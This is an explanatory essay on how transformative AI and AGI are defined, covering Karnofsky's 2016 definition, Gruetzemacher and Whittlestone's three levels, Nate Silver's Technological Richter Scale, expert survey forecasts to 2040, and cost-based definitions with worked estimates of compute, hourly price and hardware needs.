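# Defining transformative AI by its effects on society, and how the definition changes the forecast

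## The original definition of transformative AI

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Holden Karnofsky defined the term in May 2016 for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization that became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. He used it to explain why the organization would make the risks of advanced AI a major priority that year. The Center for the Governance of AI reused his wording in 2018, according to an entry on LessWrong, an online forum, and forecasters still use the definition as a target for their predictions.

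The term "transformative AI" describes an AI's effect on society, whereas most other names for advanced AI describe its abilities, usually by comparison with a person. A machine that lacked most human abilities could still change society a great deal if the few things it did well were important enough. Even a machine that equaled a person at every task could change little if running it cost more than almost anyone could pay.

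### Why Karnofsky defined AI by its effects

*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) considers AI as a cause for Open Philanthropy to fund. The organization ranked causes partly by importance, meaning how many people a development would affect and how deeply. It also practiced what it called hits-based giving, in which one rare, enormous success makes up for many failures, so it paid close attention to extreme outcomes even when they were unlikely. Its work on US policy had considered changes worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year, but Karnofsky thought a larger scale was appropriate for AI. He suggested starting from the most significant developments in history and checking whether anything in a given field could compare, though he expected that for most causes nothing would. His own list began with the agricultural and industrial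 revolutions.

Karnofsky set aside whether a machine has humanlike consciousness or emotions, because it makes no difference to that comparison. A machine also doesn't need the full range of human abilities to count as transformative. He imagined systems that analyze scientific literature, generate hypotheses and design experiments, and that speed up technological progress as much as the industrial revolution did. Such systems might outperform people in only a handful of domains. He wanted his term to include them, partly because their benefits and risks could differ from those of an AI that surpasses people at everything and still deserve attention.

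### The rough definition and the detailed one

His rough definition covers any AI which "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Since this leaves a great deal to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition, which an AI development meets if it fits at least one of three descriptions:

- **The scientist alternative.** AI systems can perform all the necessary functions of human scientists, without human help, in developing some other technology, and people eventually credit that technology as the main driver of a transition on the scale of the two revolutions.
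- **The jobs alternative.** AI systems can perform, without help, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or earned over half of the world's wages (or both), "for costs in the same range" as employing people.
- **The technology alternative.** Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology built around AI becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition itself.

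The scientist alternative tests what the systems could do alone. Karnofsky thought human scientists might well keep working with them, and that the two together might be faster than the systems alone.

He wrote that neither the rough definition nor the detailed one strictly implies the other, though he thought that anything meeting the detailed definition would quite likely meet the rough one. The jobs alternative shows how AI could meet only the detailed definition. Suppose a company builds systems that can do most of the world's paid work at human prices, but law or habit keeps employers from using them. The systems would meet the detailed definition without having caused a revolution. The scientist and technology alternatives avoid this problem because their wording includes the historical comparison, but nobody can confirm that either has come true until the transition is far enough along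 to judge.

### Only the jobs alternative mentions cost

Of the three descriptions, only the one about jobs limits what the AI can cost. Suppose a laboratory runs ten AI systems, each costing a billion dollars a year, and they design an energy source so cheap that the world economy reorganizes around it. Each system costs thousands of times as much as a human researcher, so they fall far short of the jobs description. They still meet the one about scientists, because other people can copy the energy source without being able to afford the AI systems.

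The original definition covered two different scenarios. In one, AI labor is cheap enough to replace human labor across the economy. In the other, a few very expensive systems make discoveries that everyone can use. Later definitions often included only the first scenario, and one fixed the price of AI labor at $25 an hour.

Karnofsky meant "transformative AI" to be, for the most part, a looser term than those that require human-level ability, so a machine with human-level ability would nearly always count. In a footnote to the post as Open Philanthropy published it, he allowed that such a machine might not meet the detailed definition if it could not compete with people on cost. He thought this discrepancy was minor because computing gets cheaper.

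That seems right over a century but is less clear over twenty years. If a system costs 100 times as much as the person it would replace, and the cost halves every two years, it will take about thirteen years to fall to the person's wage. A forecaster who cares about the jobs alternative has to add those thirteen years to the date, while one who cares about the scientist alternative may not need to add any.

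### At least 10% within 20 years

Using the detailed definition, Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% probability of transformative AI within 20 years. He was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would also yield an estimate of at least 10%, and highly confident that it would yield at least 1%. For comparison, he estimated a probability of 5% or less that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat over the same period.

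The choice of 20 years was based on philanthropy, not computer science. In a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky explained that philanthropy often takes a very long time to produce results, so a funder should treat even a 20-year window as urgent. He added that transformative AI was quite plausibly more than a century away.

Karnofsky admitted that his evidence was thin. Surveys of AI researchers were consistent with his 10% figure, but he suspected that the respondents had answered without much thought. Comparisons of computer power with the human brain had little bearing on what AI would be able to do. He put more weight on long conversations with three young researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who were listing the core problems that AI had yet to solve. The list did not look especially long, and several of the problems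 seemed likely to share solutions. He acknowledged that the three were his friends and not a representative sample, and that outsiders could not check conversations that nobody had written up. The 10% is best read as a carefully considered lower bound from one well-informed group.

It also rested on the breadth of the definition. Karnofsky wrote that it mattered to his views that there were many possible paths to transformative AI, not all of which required replicating most of what human brains do. If each of the three alternatives has a 4% chance of coming true within 20 years, and the three are independent, the chance that at least one comes true is 1 − 0.96³, or about 11.5%. Progress in AI would probably make all three more likely at once, so they would overlap and the total would be lower. If they always came true together, it would be only 4%. But the total can never be lower than the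 chance of the most likely alternative, and removing an alternative can never raise it.

### How large a change Open Philanthropy meant

Readers took the definition to mean something much smaller. Luke Muehlhauser, also of Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2019, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, that most people who came across it misunderstood it, and understandably so. He put part of the blame on talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", a phrase that sounds similar and usually refers to a far more modest change. (Other writers have since proposed separate names for different degrees of transformation.)

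Muehlhauser showed how large a change he had in mind by charting six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history: life expectancy, economic output per person, the share of people in extreme poverty, energy use per person, war-making capacity, and the share of people living in a democracy. He included war-making capacity as a proxy for technology in general, since a society that can fly bombs across the world in hours can also fly passengers.

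According to Muehlhauser's *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, the longer study behind the charts, average life expectancy worldwide was probably between 25 and 30 years before industrialization and had risen by about 36 years by 2000. The study puts output per person at roughly 90 to 200 dollars a year (at 1990 prices) from ancient times until 1800, 679 dollars in 1900 and 6,539 dollars in 2000. On these charts, the Black Death and the two world wars look small next to the rise that followed industrialization.

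Muehlhauser found no usable long-run data on happiness or social ties, and his figures for energy and war-making cover only the leading regions of East and West. He also assumed, without trying to prove it, that the industrial revolution caused the rise. These limitations do little to obscure the scale of the change, which was his point. Even a universal cure for cancer would fall well short of that scale. Muehlhauser thought its impact would likely be vastly smaller than that of AI able to automate most human labor. This sets a demanding standard for the scientist alternative, one that an expensive AI system would not meet by making a single great medical discovery.

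The 2019 note restates Karnofsky's forecast as a chance of at least 10% that transformative AI "will be developed by 2036". In a footnote to the version Open Philanthropy published, Muehlhauser explains that he meant the transformation might be more or less locked in by then, even if the world did not yet look transformed. He compares this to the industrial revolution, whose eventual effects may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, when most of them had yet to happen.

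### Terms that forecasters use

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that matches or beats people across most kinds of work, though the exact wording varies. In 2016 Karnofsky quoted Wikipedia's definition, a machine that could perform "any intellectual task that a human being can". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia both said that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) noted that neither named a definition or a test. George Musser wrote in *Scientific American* that same month that AGI had arrived years earlier by some older definitions, while AI still lacked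 essential faculties by others.

The meaning of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has changed over the years. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom coined the term for the expert survey described in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. They defined it as a machine that can do the work of most professions "at least as well as a typical human", whatever the price. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, use a much stricter definition, under which unaided machines can accomplish every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to judge whether this was feasible and to ignore whether anyone would adopt the machines. The AI Futures Project, in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, uses the same initials for "human-level machine intelligence", which covers only cognitive tasks and has no condition about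 price.

A forecaster's median year is the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. Grace and colleagues combined the answers of 1,714 researchers in 2023 and got a median year of 2047 for their version of HLMI. That year marks even odds rather than a predicted arrival date, and the same answers gave a 10% chance by 2027. "Median" can also mean the middle answer in a group, which very late guesses shift less than they shift the average. In one set of answers that Karnofsky cited, the middle answer for the year by which HLMI had a 10% chance of arriving was 2024, while the average was 2034.

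An operationalization is a measurable stand-in for a vague idea. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI with the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It measures this with adapted human psychological tests in ten areas, such as memory and reasoning, and scores GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. Forecasting websites depend on stand-ins like this because someone must eventually decide whether the event happened. The stand-in is usually narrower than the idea and so easier to reach. Sarma and colleagues point out that this probably makes the dates on such sites too early for AGI in the broader sense. For transformative AI, the usual stand-in is a threshold of economic growth.

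A probability means nothing until someone attaches an event and a date to it. Imagine a doctor who thinks about AI and X-rays, and who holds all of these beliefs at once:

| Event | By 2030 | By 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| A machine exists that reads X-rays as well as a specialist | 70% | 95% |
| Machines that good read most of the world's X-rays | 5% | 50% |

If a journalist asks how likely "AI radiology" is, the doctor can truthfully answer 5%, 50%, 70% or 95%. Two newspapers could print different numbers and report that experts disagree, even though both numbers came from the same doctor and her views hadn't changed. In each column of the table, the bottom number can never exceed the top one, because the machines must exist before they can read most of the world's X-rays.

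Karnofsky's 10% was the probability that at least one of his three alternatives would happen by 2036. Quoting it as the chance that AI will do most people's jobs at human prices by 2036 substitutes a narrower event, for which his forecast sets no minimum probability.

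## How large a change counts

Karnofsky compared AI with the industrial revolution but didn't specify which of the revolution's features AI would have to match. The revolution's effects were large, reached most parts of life, and lasted. Many changes have only one or two of these features. The lockdowns of 2020 disrupted daily life for billions of people within weeks, but most of the restrictions were gone three years later. The QWERTY keyboard, patented in 1878, is still on nearly every desk, though little would be different if another layout had become standard.

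Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, treat the size, breadth and permanence of a change as separate parts of the concept. They found four earlier definitions ambiguous. Allan Dafoe's, from 2018, referred to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power" without defining "radical". Michael Horowitz's covered AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence, which is a huge range of systems. Karnofsky's definition and a later one by Baobao Zhang and Dafoe were more specific because they compared the change to the industrial revolution, but it was still unclear what a comparable change would look like.

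### Three levels of transformation

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone require permanence of every transformative change. They call a change practically irreversible if no motivated group could undo it with the will, knowledge and resources that exist by then. Breadth is the number of aspects of life that change, and what they call extremity is the size of the change relative to its period. They combine these into three levels:

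| Level | What the AI could bring about | Historical analogue |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Practically irreversible change, mainly in one domain such as warfare or education | The effect of nuclear weapons on warfare |
| Transformative | Practically irreversible change in most important aspects of life and society | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | Change of the same breadth that also radically shifts measures of human progress and well-being, or reverses trends that had seemed irreversible | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

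Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use "transformative AI", without a qualifier, for their middle level, whereas Karnofsky's definition requires a change as large as those at their top level. Two people can therefore agree that transformative AI is likely while one imagines a change like electrification and the other a change like the whole of industrialization.

The levels also lead to very different dates. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought existing AI might already be enough for the narrow level if governments used it more widely, for instance in surveillance or swarms of armed drones. They thought AI could plausibly reach the middle level within about a decade, perhaps through software that people can operate in ordinary language. They considered the top level more speculative and expected it to come from systems that together perform most economically relevant tasks, or that automate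 much of science. They noted that many people believed this level was hundreds or thousands of years away, if it was possible at all.

### Nuclear weapons, electricity and the industrial revolution

Electricity fits its level well because the change it brought is practically irreversible and broad. Removing electricity now would disrupt hospitals and trade so badly that many people would die. Economists call it a general-purpose technology, meaning one that starts with much room for improvement and ends up with many uses and many effects on other industries. But Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argue that electricity alone did not change measures of human well-being as sharply as the industrial revolution did.

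Nuclear weapons are harder to classify. They changed the world permanently, because the knowledge of how to build them can't be erased, but their effects have mostly stayed within war and international relations. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone chart two measures of long-term progress, economic output and war-making capacity, and nuclear weapons raised the second enormously. They still don't count as radically transformative, because that level also requires broad effects. An AI weapon that could kill most of humanity might be placed on the lowest level for the same reason, at least until somebody used it.

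Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone acknowledge in a footnote that breadth and extremity don't always increase together, and say that for practical reasons they concentrate on cases where they do. They also concede that autonomous weapons might have much wider effects if they led to a war between great powers. The three levels work reasonably well for technologies that spread through an economy, but they are a poor guide to how much a dangerous, specialized technology matters.

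The industrial revolution raises a different difficulty because it was a period, not a technology. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use the name for both the arrival of steam and coal in Britain and the broader shift to sustained growth. Electricity contributed to that growth, so when they rank the revolution above electricity, they are partly comparing a whole with one of its parts. They accept that there is no clear evidence of any single technology causing a change this large by itself, but reply that "AI" may not be a single technology either. It is arguably a method that produces a cluster of technologies, including language processing, computer vision and robots that learn. That makes the comparison fairer, but a forecaster then has to decide how much of the cluster, and of everything people build with it, to credit to AI.

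### Potential and actual effects

In 2023, Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, surveyed the terms used for advanced AI. According to Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI scenarios, he found four broad ways of defining it: by its form and architecture, by the path that leads to it, by its general effects on society, and by particular critical capabilities. He placed "transformative AI" among the definitions based on societal effects, and found that it was the preferred term in influential reports from Open Philanthropy and from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends.

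A definition based on effects can refer to the effects a system could have or to the ones it does have. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone used potential effects, defining each of their levels as AI "with the potential to lead to" a certain kind of change, because nobody can be certain in advance how much a given type of AI will change society. Convergence Analysis borrowed much of their wording but used actual effects, defining transformative AI as AI that "causes significant, irreversible changes broad enough to impact all of society".

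The objection to using actual effects is that they depend on how people respond. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone gave the example of mass surveillance, which they wrote AI already made possible for a government with enough money. They thought this might permanently strengthen authoritarian states against dissent, but that whether it did depended more on politics than on technology. Similarly, a law banning a very capable AI could stop it from ever counting as transformative.

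Defining transformative AI by its actual effects can make two forecasters seem to disagree about AI when they really disagree about politics. Suppose both think there is a 60% chance that by 2040 somebody will build an AI able to transform society. One thinks there is a 50% chance that governments would then let people use it widely, so he puts the chance of a transformation by 2040 at no more than 30%. The other puts the chance that governments would allow it at 90%, so his upper limit is 54%.

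Defining the term by potential removes the discrepancy, because the law changes how people use the system, not what it can do. Both forecasters would then answer 60%. That number is also more useful to a legislature deciding whether to pass the law, since the other figures already include a guess about how the legislature will vote.

Almost any technology could change the world if enough people used it in the right way, so a definition based on potential needs to state the conditions of use. Epoch AI defined transformative AI as AI that would bring about a change comparable to the industrial revolution "if deployed widely". In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) took similar care when they asked about the speed of AI progress. They told respondents to consider only what AI would be capable of, since regulation, social norms or slow integration might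 keep people from using it for everything it could do. Even with such conditions, if a ban prevented wide deployment, somebody would have to judge what would have happened without it, and nobody could observe that as long as the ban held.

For most purposes this drawback seems acceptable, provided that forecasters say whether they mean AI that could transform society or AI that actually does. Because an AI that has transformed society must have had the potential to do so, the probability of the potential can never be lower than the probability of the effect.

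A technology's potential can have large effects of its own when everyone knows about it, so the line between potential and actual effects isn't always sharp. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but the possibility that one might has shaped relations between the great powers ever since.

### The Technological Richter Scale

In his book *On the Edge* (2024), the writer and statistician Nate Silver proposed a scale for the impact of any technology. He modeled it on the Richter scale for earthquakes. Like that scale, it is logarithmic, so each level stands for about ten times the impact of the one below, and its higher levels are correspondingly rare.

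The lowest levels of Silver's scale are for ideas that hardly spread beyond their inventors. A leading brand of windshield wipers is at Level 5, and the videocassette recorder is near the top of Level 6. Level 7 is for the leading technologies of a decade, such as credit cards and social media. Level 8 is for candidates for technology of the century, such as electricity, cars and the internet. Level 9 is for the most important inventions of all time, such as fire, the wheel, agriculture and the printing press. A Level 10 technology begins a new epoch for the whole planet, as AI would if it took over humanity's dominant position.

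Silver's description of the levels lists inventions rather than periods, and does not include the industrial revolution. Murphy and colleagues added it when they turned the scale into a survey question, and put it at Level 9 with agriculture and the wheel. Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* also ranks it below Level 10. If the industrial revolution belongs at Level 9, Karnofsky's definition corresponds to Level 9 or above.

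Silver's scale and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's levels put two of the three test cases in opposite orders:

| Case | Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's level | Technological Richter Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Narrowly transformative (lowest) | 9 |
| Electricity | Transformative (middle) | 8 |
| Industrial revolution | Radically transformative (highest) | 9, in the survey's version |

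Silver admits that nuclear weapons are an odd case, since their effect on daily life isn't obvious to people in a country with a nuclear umbrella. He puts them at Level 9 because they were the first invention that could have destroyed humanity, and he weights that possibility by how bad it would be. He counts potential harm, while Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone count the parts of life that changed. Neither ranking is wrong, but because they measure different things, no level on Silver's scale corresponds to "narrowly transformative".

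Other placements are debatable too. In *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, Zvi Mowshowitz finds the concept highly useful but disagrees with Silver's decision to put blockchain at Level 7, above the microwave oven. When he asked his readers to compare technologies within Level 8, they chose electricity over both cars and the internet by a wide margin. Nobody has a unit for a technology's impact, so the factor of ten between levels is closer to a metaphor than a measurement.

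### What experts expect by 2040

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a regular survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its members include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers, people who work in the AI industry, and superforecasters, whose predictions in earlier tournaments were unusually accurate. In mid-2025, and again between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the institute asked them to divide 100% among the levels of Silver's scale according to the impact AI would have had by the end of 2040.

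The results of the later survey are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On average, experts gave AI a 35% chance of being at Level 8, 24% at Level 9 and 11% at Level 10. Superforecasters gave 34%, 23% and 8.5%. Since AI can end up at only one level, the chance of reaching at least a given level is the sum of the chances for that level and all those above it:

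| Impact of AI by the end of 2040 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| At least Level 8 (electricity) | 35 + 24 + 11 = 70% | 65.5% |
| At least Level 9 (agriculture) | 24 + 11 = 35% | 31.5% |
| Level 10 (the rise of humans) | 11% | 8.5% |

The same experts gave the 70%, 35% and 11% estimates in answer to the same question. They think transformative AI by 2040 is likely (70%) if "transformative" means as important as electricity, which is roughly Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's middle level, but unlikely (35%) if it means as important as agriculture or the industrial revolution, as Karnofsky's definition requires.

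These forecasts are of actual effects, so an expert who expects extremely capable AI by 2040 but slow adoption would choose a low level. According to Murphy and colleagues, several panelists who expected a low level in 2025 argued that the higher ones would require political, economic, regulatory and cultural change as well as technical breakthroughs. Others pointed to shortages of energy and chips. The 35% is therefore a minimum for the chance these experts would give to AI that merely has the potential for change on that scale.

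The forecasts have risen slightly since 2025. Among the experts who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the share who considered Level 8 the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%. The superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89. Most participants (74%) stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% raised it by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one.

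How much the forecast changed between 2025 and 2026 also depends on the definition. Murphy and colleagues reported that in 2025 experts gave a 32% chance of at least Level 9, three points below the 2026 figure. The two averages don't come from exactly the same group of people, so a difference that small may not reflect a real change in opinion. Much of the shift seems to have been from lower levels to Level 8, which would matter a good deal to someone whose standard is electricity but hardly at all to someone whose standard is the industrial revolution.

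Silver's own estimates are higher. In the ChinaTalk interview *Nate Silver on AI, Politics, and Power*, he gave roughly a 25% chance that AI would have an overwhelming effect fairly soon and another 25% that this would happen over one to three decades. The remaining 50% was for AI becoming more important than the internet or the car without fundamentally reshaping human affairs. That leaves almost nothing for Level 7 or below, which got 30% in the experts' answers. His forecast extends well past 2040, which explains some of the difference but probably not all of it.

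There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on any of these percentages. The institute will never score the answers, because it considers the question inherently subjective. Panelists in 2025 couldn't agree on AI's level at the time. Some argued that it had already reached Level 8, while others put it at Level 5 or 6 and described it as an extension of the internet. Silver puts the internet at Level 8. The question also asks about AI's "net impact", which a respondent could reasonably take to mean benefits minus harms. On that reading, an AI that cured most diseases and also destroyed most democracies might get a modest score, although it would have changed the world as much as any technology in history.

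The boundary between Levels 9 and 10 is also uncertain. Mowshowitz finds it hard to imagine AI reaching Level 9 without reaching Level 10 soon afterward, because systems that powerful would probably help build something smarter than people. The experts gave Level 9 more than twice the probability of Level 10, so either they disagree with him or they think AI might have reached Level 9 but not yet Level 10 by 2040.

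The answer matters because so much of the expected impact is at the top of the scale. If each level stands for ten times the impact of the one below, and Level 8 counts as 1 unit, then Level 9 counts as 10 and Level 10 as 100. Multiplying these by the experts' probabilities gives 0.35 units from Level 8, 2.4 from Level 9 and 11 from Level 10. About 80% of the expected impact then comes from Level 10, to which the experts gave an 11% chance. A funder that looks for rare, enormous outcomes, as Open Philanthropy did, would have reason to care more about that 11% than about the 70% chance of Level 8 or above.

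## AI as a cheap substitute for human work

Silver's scale ranks an AI by its impact, regardless of what it costs to run. Under other definitions, advanced AI has arrived only when it can replace people at a cost employers could afford. These are usually called definitions of AGI or HLMI, but people use them to forecast much the same transformation. They resemble the jobs alternative in Karnofsky's definition.

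### Four definitions and their prices

The figure of $25 an hour comes from the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In September 2022 the fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for work that substantially changed its probabilities about AI. Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022) explained what the fund meant by AGI in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*. They asked readers to imagine a world where computer programs can do any job a person can "for $25/hr or less", and where some companies have AI managers, AI workers and no people.

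The fund didn't require that world to exist. It would count AGI as developed once AI systems powered a "comparably profound transformation (in economic terms or otherwise)". The $25 therefore indicates only how large the change must be. Beckstead and colleagues thought that PASTA, Karnofsky's name for AI that automates scientific and technological progress, would probably count. AI that couldn't do every job might also count, for instance because people still wanted emotional support from other people. Human extinction would count automatically, even though it might not show up as economic growth.

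FTX went bankrupt that November, the fund's staff resigned, and Open Philanthropy (2023) ran a smaller successor contest with $225,000 in prizes. The contest defined AGI, roughly, as AI that people can "quickly and affordably" train to do nearly every task of economic or strategic value "at roughly human cost or less". This limits the cost of both the training and the work. The definition doesn't mention AI that has equal effects by other means, but the contest welcomed essays on related concepts, including transformative AI and PASTA, because the organization's real interest was in whether advanced AI might threaten humanity's existence.

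The version of HLMI that Grace and colleagues use is stricter about price, since the machines must cost less than human workers. LEAP's definition of AGI is more lenient, allowing a system to cost up to five times as much to run as equivalent human labor. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panelists when more than half of them would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

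| Definition | Cost condition | Scale condition | Physical work | Escape clause for equal effects by other means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future Fund's AGI | $25 an hour or less | Implied by the size of the transformation | Included | Yes |
| Open Philanthropy's AGI | Roughly human cost or less, with affordable training | None | Included by implication | No, though the contest welcomed essays on related concepts |
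| HLMI | Less than human cost | None | Included | No |
| LEAP's AGI | Up to five times human cost | None, but the system must be on sale | Excluded | No |

A fixed price and a relative price can give opposite verdicts on the same machine. The next table shows the most an AI could cost per hour and still satisfy each cost condition, for three workers who cost their employers different amounts:

| Human worker's cost per hour | Future Fund's price | Open Philanthropy's AGI | HLMI | LEAP's AGI |
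|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $25 | About $5 | Under $5 | $25 |
| $25 | $25 | About $25 | Under $25 | $125 |
| $150 | $25 | About $150 | Under $150 | $750 |

An AI engineer that costs $100 an hour and replaces a human who costs $150 is too expensive to meet the Future Fund's standard of $25 an hour, but cheap enough for the other three definitions. An AI clerk that costs $20 an hour meets the Future Fund's standard, but no employer would use it to replace a person who earns $5 an hour. Applied worldwide, the $25 standard is therefore harder to meet than one based on human cost in rich countries, and easier in poor countries.

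The escape clause matters even more, because it means a handful of systems at $10,000 an hour could qualify if they changed the world enough. Without it, the Future Fund's definition would be among the strictest of the four, since it covers every job. One well-known estimate, a chance of under 1% by 2043, depends on a definition of this kind without the clause.

### From computation to an hourly price

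An AI's hourly price depends first on how much computation it needs to do an hour of human work. Nobody can measure this for work that AI can't yet do, but there are two rough ways to estimate it.

One way to estimate how much computation an AI needs to do an hour of human work is to start from current language models. They perform about two arithmetic operations per parameter (a number learned in training) for every token, or fragment of a word, that they read or write. If a model uses 200 billion parameters at a time and handles a million tokens while doing an hour's worth of human work, it needs 2 × 200 billion × 1 million, or 4 × 10¹⁷ operations. Another way is to start from the brain. If the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, a common but very uncertain guess, an hour of thinking takes 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, nine times as many.

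Suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, about the same as Nvidia's H100 from 2022, and rents for $3 an hour. If it achieves 30% of its peak in practice, it performs about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ useful operations an hour. An hour of human-equivalent work then costs about $1.10 in computation by the first estimate and $10 by the second. Both are well below $25, so on these assumptions the price of computation is not the main obstacle.

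Failed attempts and supervision can easily multiply the cost of using AI. If each attempt costs *c* in computation and *s* in human checking, and always has the same probability *p* of success, the average cost of a finished task is (*c* + *s*) / *p*. For example, suppose an AI attempts a task that would take a person three hours. The computation costs $20, and someone who earns $60 an hour spends fifteen minutes checking the result, which adds $15. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). At that success rate, the finished task costs $35 / 0.46, or about $76, on average.

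That is a little over $25 for each hour of human work, so this hypothetical agent costs slightly more than the Future Fund's price. The computation for a single attempt costs less than $7 an hour.

The formula is also too generous, because an agent that fails a task once will often fail it again. An employer might allow the agent one attempt and have a person do the job if it fails. The expected cost is then $35 plus a 54% chance of paying $180, or about $132, which is $44 an hour. That is still less than the $180 the task would have cost without the agent. AI can therefore be worth buying long before it meets any definition in this family.

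Success rates also vary enormously by task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks that involved inference (running finished models). If every attempt cost the same, each completed coding task of this kind would cost about three times as much as a completed training-run check. Because the definitions cover all or nearly all tasks, whether AI meets them depends on the price of the work it does worst. An average over the tasks that people choose to delegate will make AI look much cheaper.

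Checking AI work can take a lot of effort even when the work is impressive. OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model on October 6, 2026. According to The Rundown AI, the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

Some sellers have begun to cover the cost when the AI fails. The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reports that some major OpenAI customers can choose to pay only for completed tasks, such as customer support conversations. Failed attempts still use computation, so the seller has to recover that cost through the price of successful ones. The arrangement works best where both sides can easily agree on whether the AI has finished the job.

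### How much hardware a tenth of the world's work would need

A company could run a single system for $5 an hour and satisfy a cost condition while replacing only a few people. A scale condition requires enough AI to do a large share of the world's work. To see how much that involves, take a tenth of all working hours and make these assumptions:

- The world has 3.5 billion workers, who each work 2,000 hours a year. That makes 7 trillion hours, of which a tenth is 700 billion.
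- An hour of human-equivalent work takes one hour on one chip of the kind described above. This falls between the two earlier estimates, which come to about 0.37 and 3.3 chip-hours.
- Each chip does useful work for 7,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year.
- Each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, networking and cooling.
- Every hour of AI work succeeds and needs no supervision.

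Dividing 700 billion hours by 7,000 gives 100 million chips, which would draw 150 gigawatts. That is about 4% of the world's average electricity use of roughly 3,500 gigawatts. At $30,000 for each chip and the equipment around it, the hardware would cost $3 trillion.

The answer depends mostly on the amount of computation in an hour of work:

| Chip-hours per hour of human-equivalent work | Chips needed | Power needed |
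|---|---|---|
| 0.37 (from language models) | 37 million | 56 gigawatts |
| 1 (middle assumption) | 100 million | 150 gigawatts |
| 3.3 (from the brain) | 330 million | 500 gigawatts |

The electricity in the bottom row is about as much as the United States uses on average. If only half of the AI's hours produced usable work, every number in the last two columns would double. Newer chips reduce both columns, because they perform several times as many operations as an H100 without drawing proportionately more power. None of this looks physically impossible, but building it would take years even if suitable software existed tomorrow.

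The calculation also assumes that the AI does desk work. A tenth of the world's hours could all be computer tasks, but HLMI and the Future Fund's cheap-AI world include farming, nursing and construction. Those jobs would also need robots, at a price within the same hourly limit.

Cost and scale affect each other. Training is a one-time expense, so a system that cost $10 billion to train must recover $10 per hour of work if it does a billion hours, but less than two cents if it does 700 billion. Scarcity raises the price. If an AI costs $5 an hour to run but there are only enough chips to replace one worker in a thousand, employers who would otherwise pay workers $100 an hour will bid the price up toward $100. A definition based on market price therefore implicitly requires scale, at least for low-paid work. One based on the cost of running the system, as LEAP's is, can be met while the AI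 is still scarce.

### Falling prices and rising bills in 2026

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token for equal AI performance fell by a factor of more than ten between April 2023 and March 2025, though unevenly across tasks. A tenfold drop in 23 months means that the price halved about every seven months. At that rate, a system that costs 100 times as much as a person would cost the same as the person in just under four years. If the price halved every two years instead, this would take about thirteen years.

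The measured fall in token prices supports the view that a cost condition adds only a short delay. But the measurement applies to performance that some model has already achieved, so it can't show when AI will first be able to do a job. It also covers the price of a token rather than a finished task. If a new agent uses ten times as many tokens to complete a job, a tenfold drop in the token price leaves the job's cost unchanged.

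Total spending on agents has meanwhile risen steeply. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* values the agents' work at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. Two of OpenAI's own reports fit a rough monthly doubling. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August 2026. The Rundown AI notes that the median was $2,400 by October.

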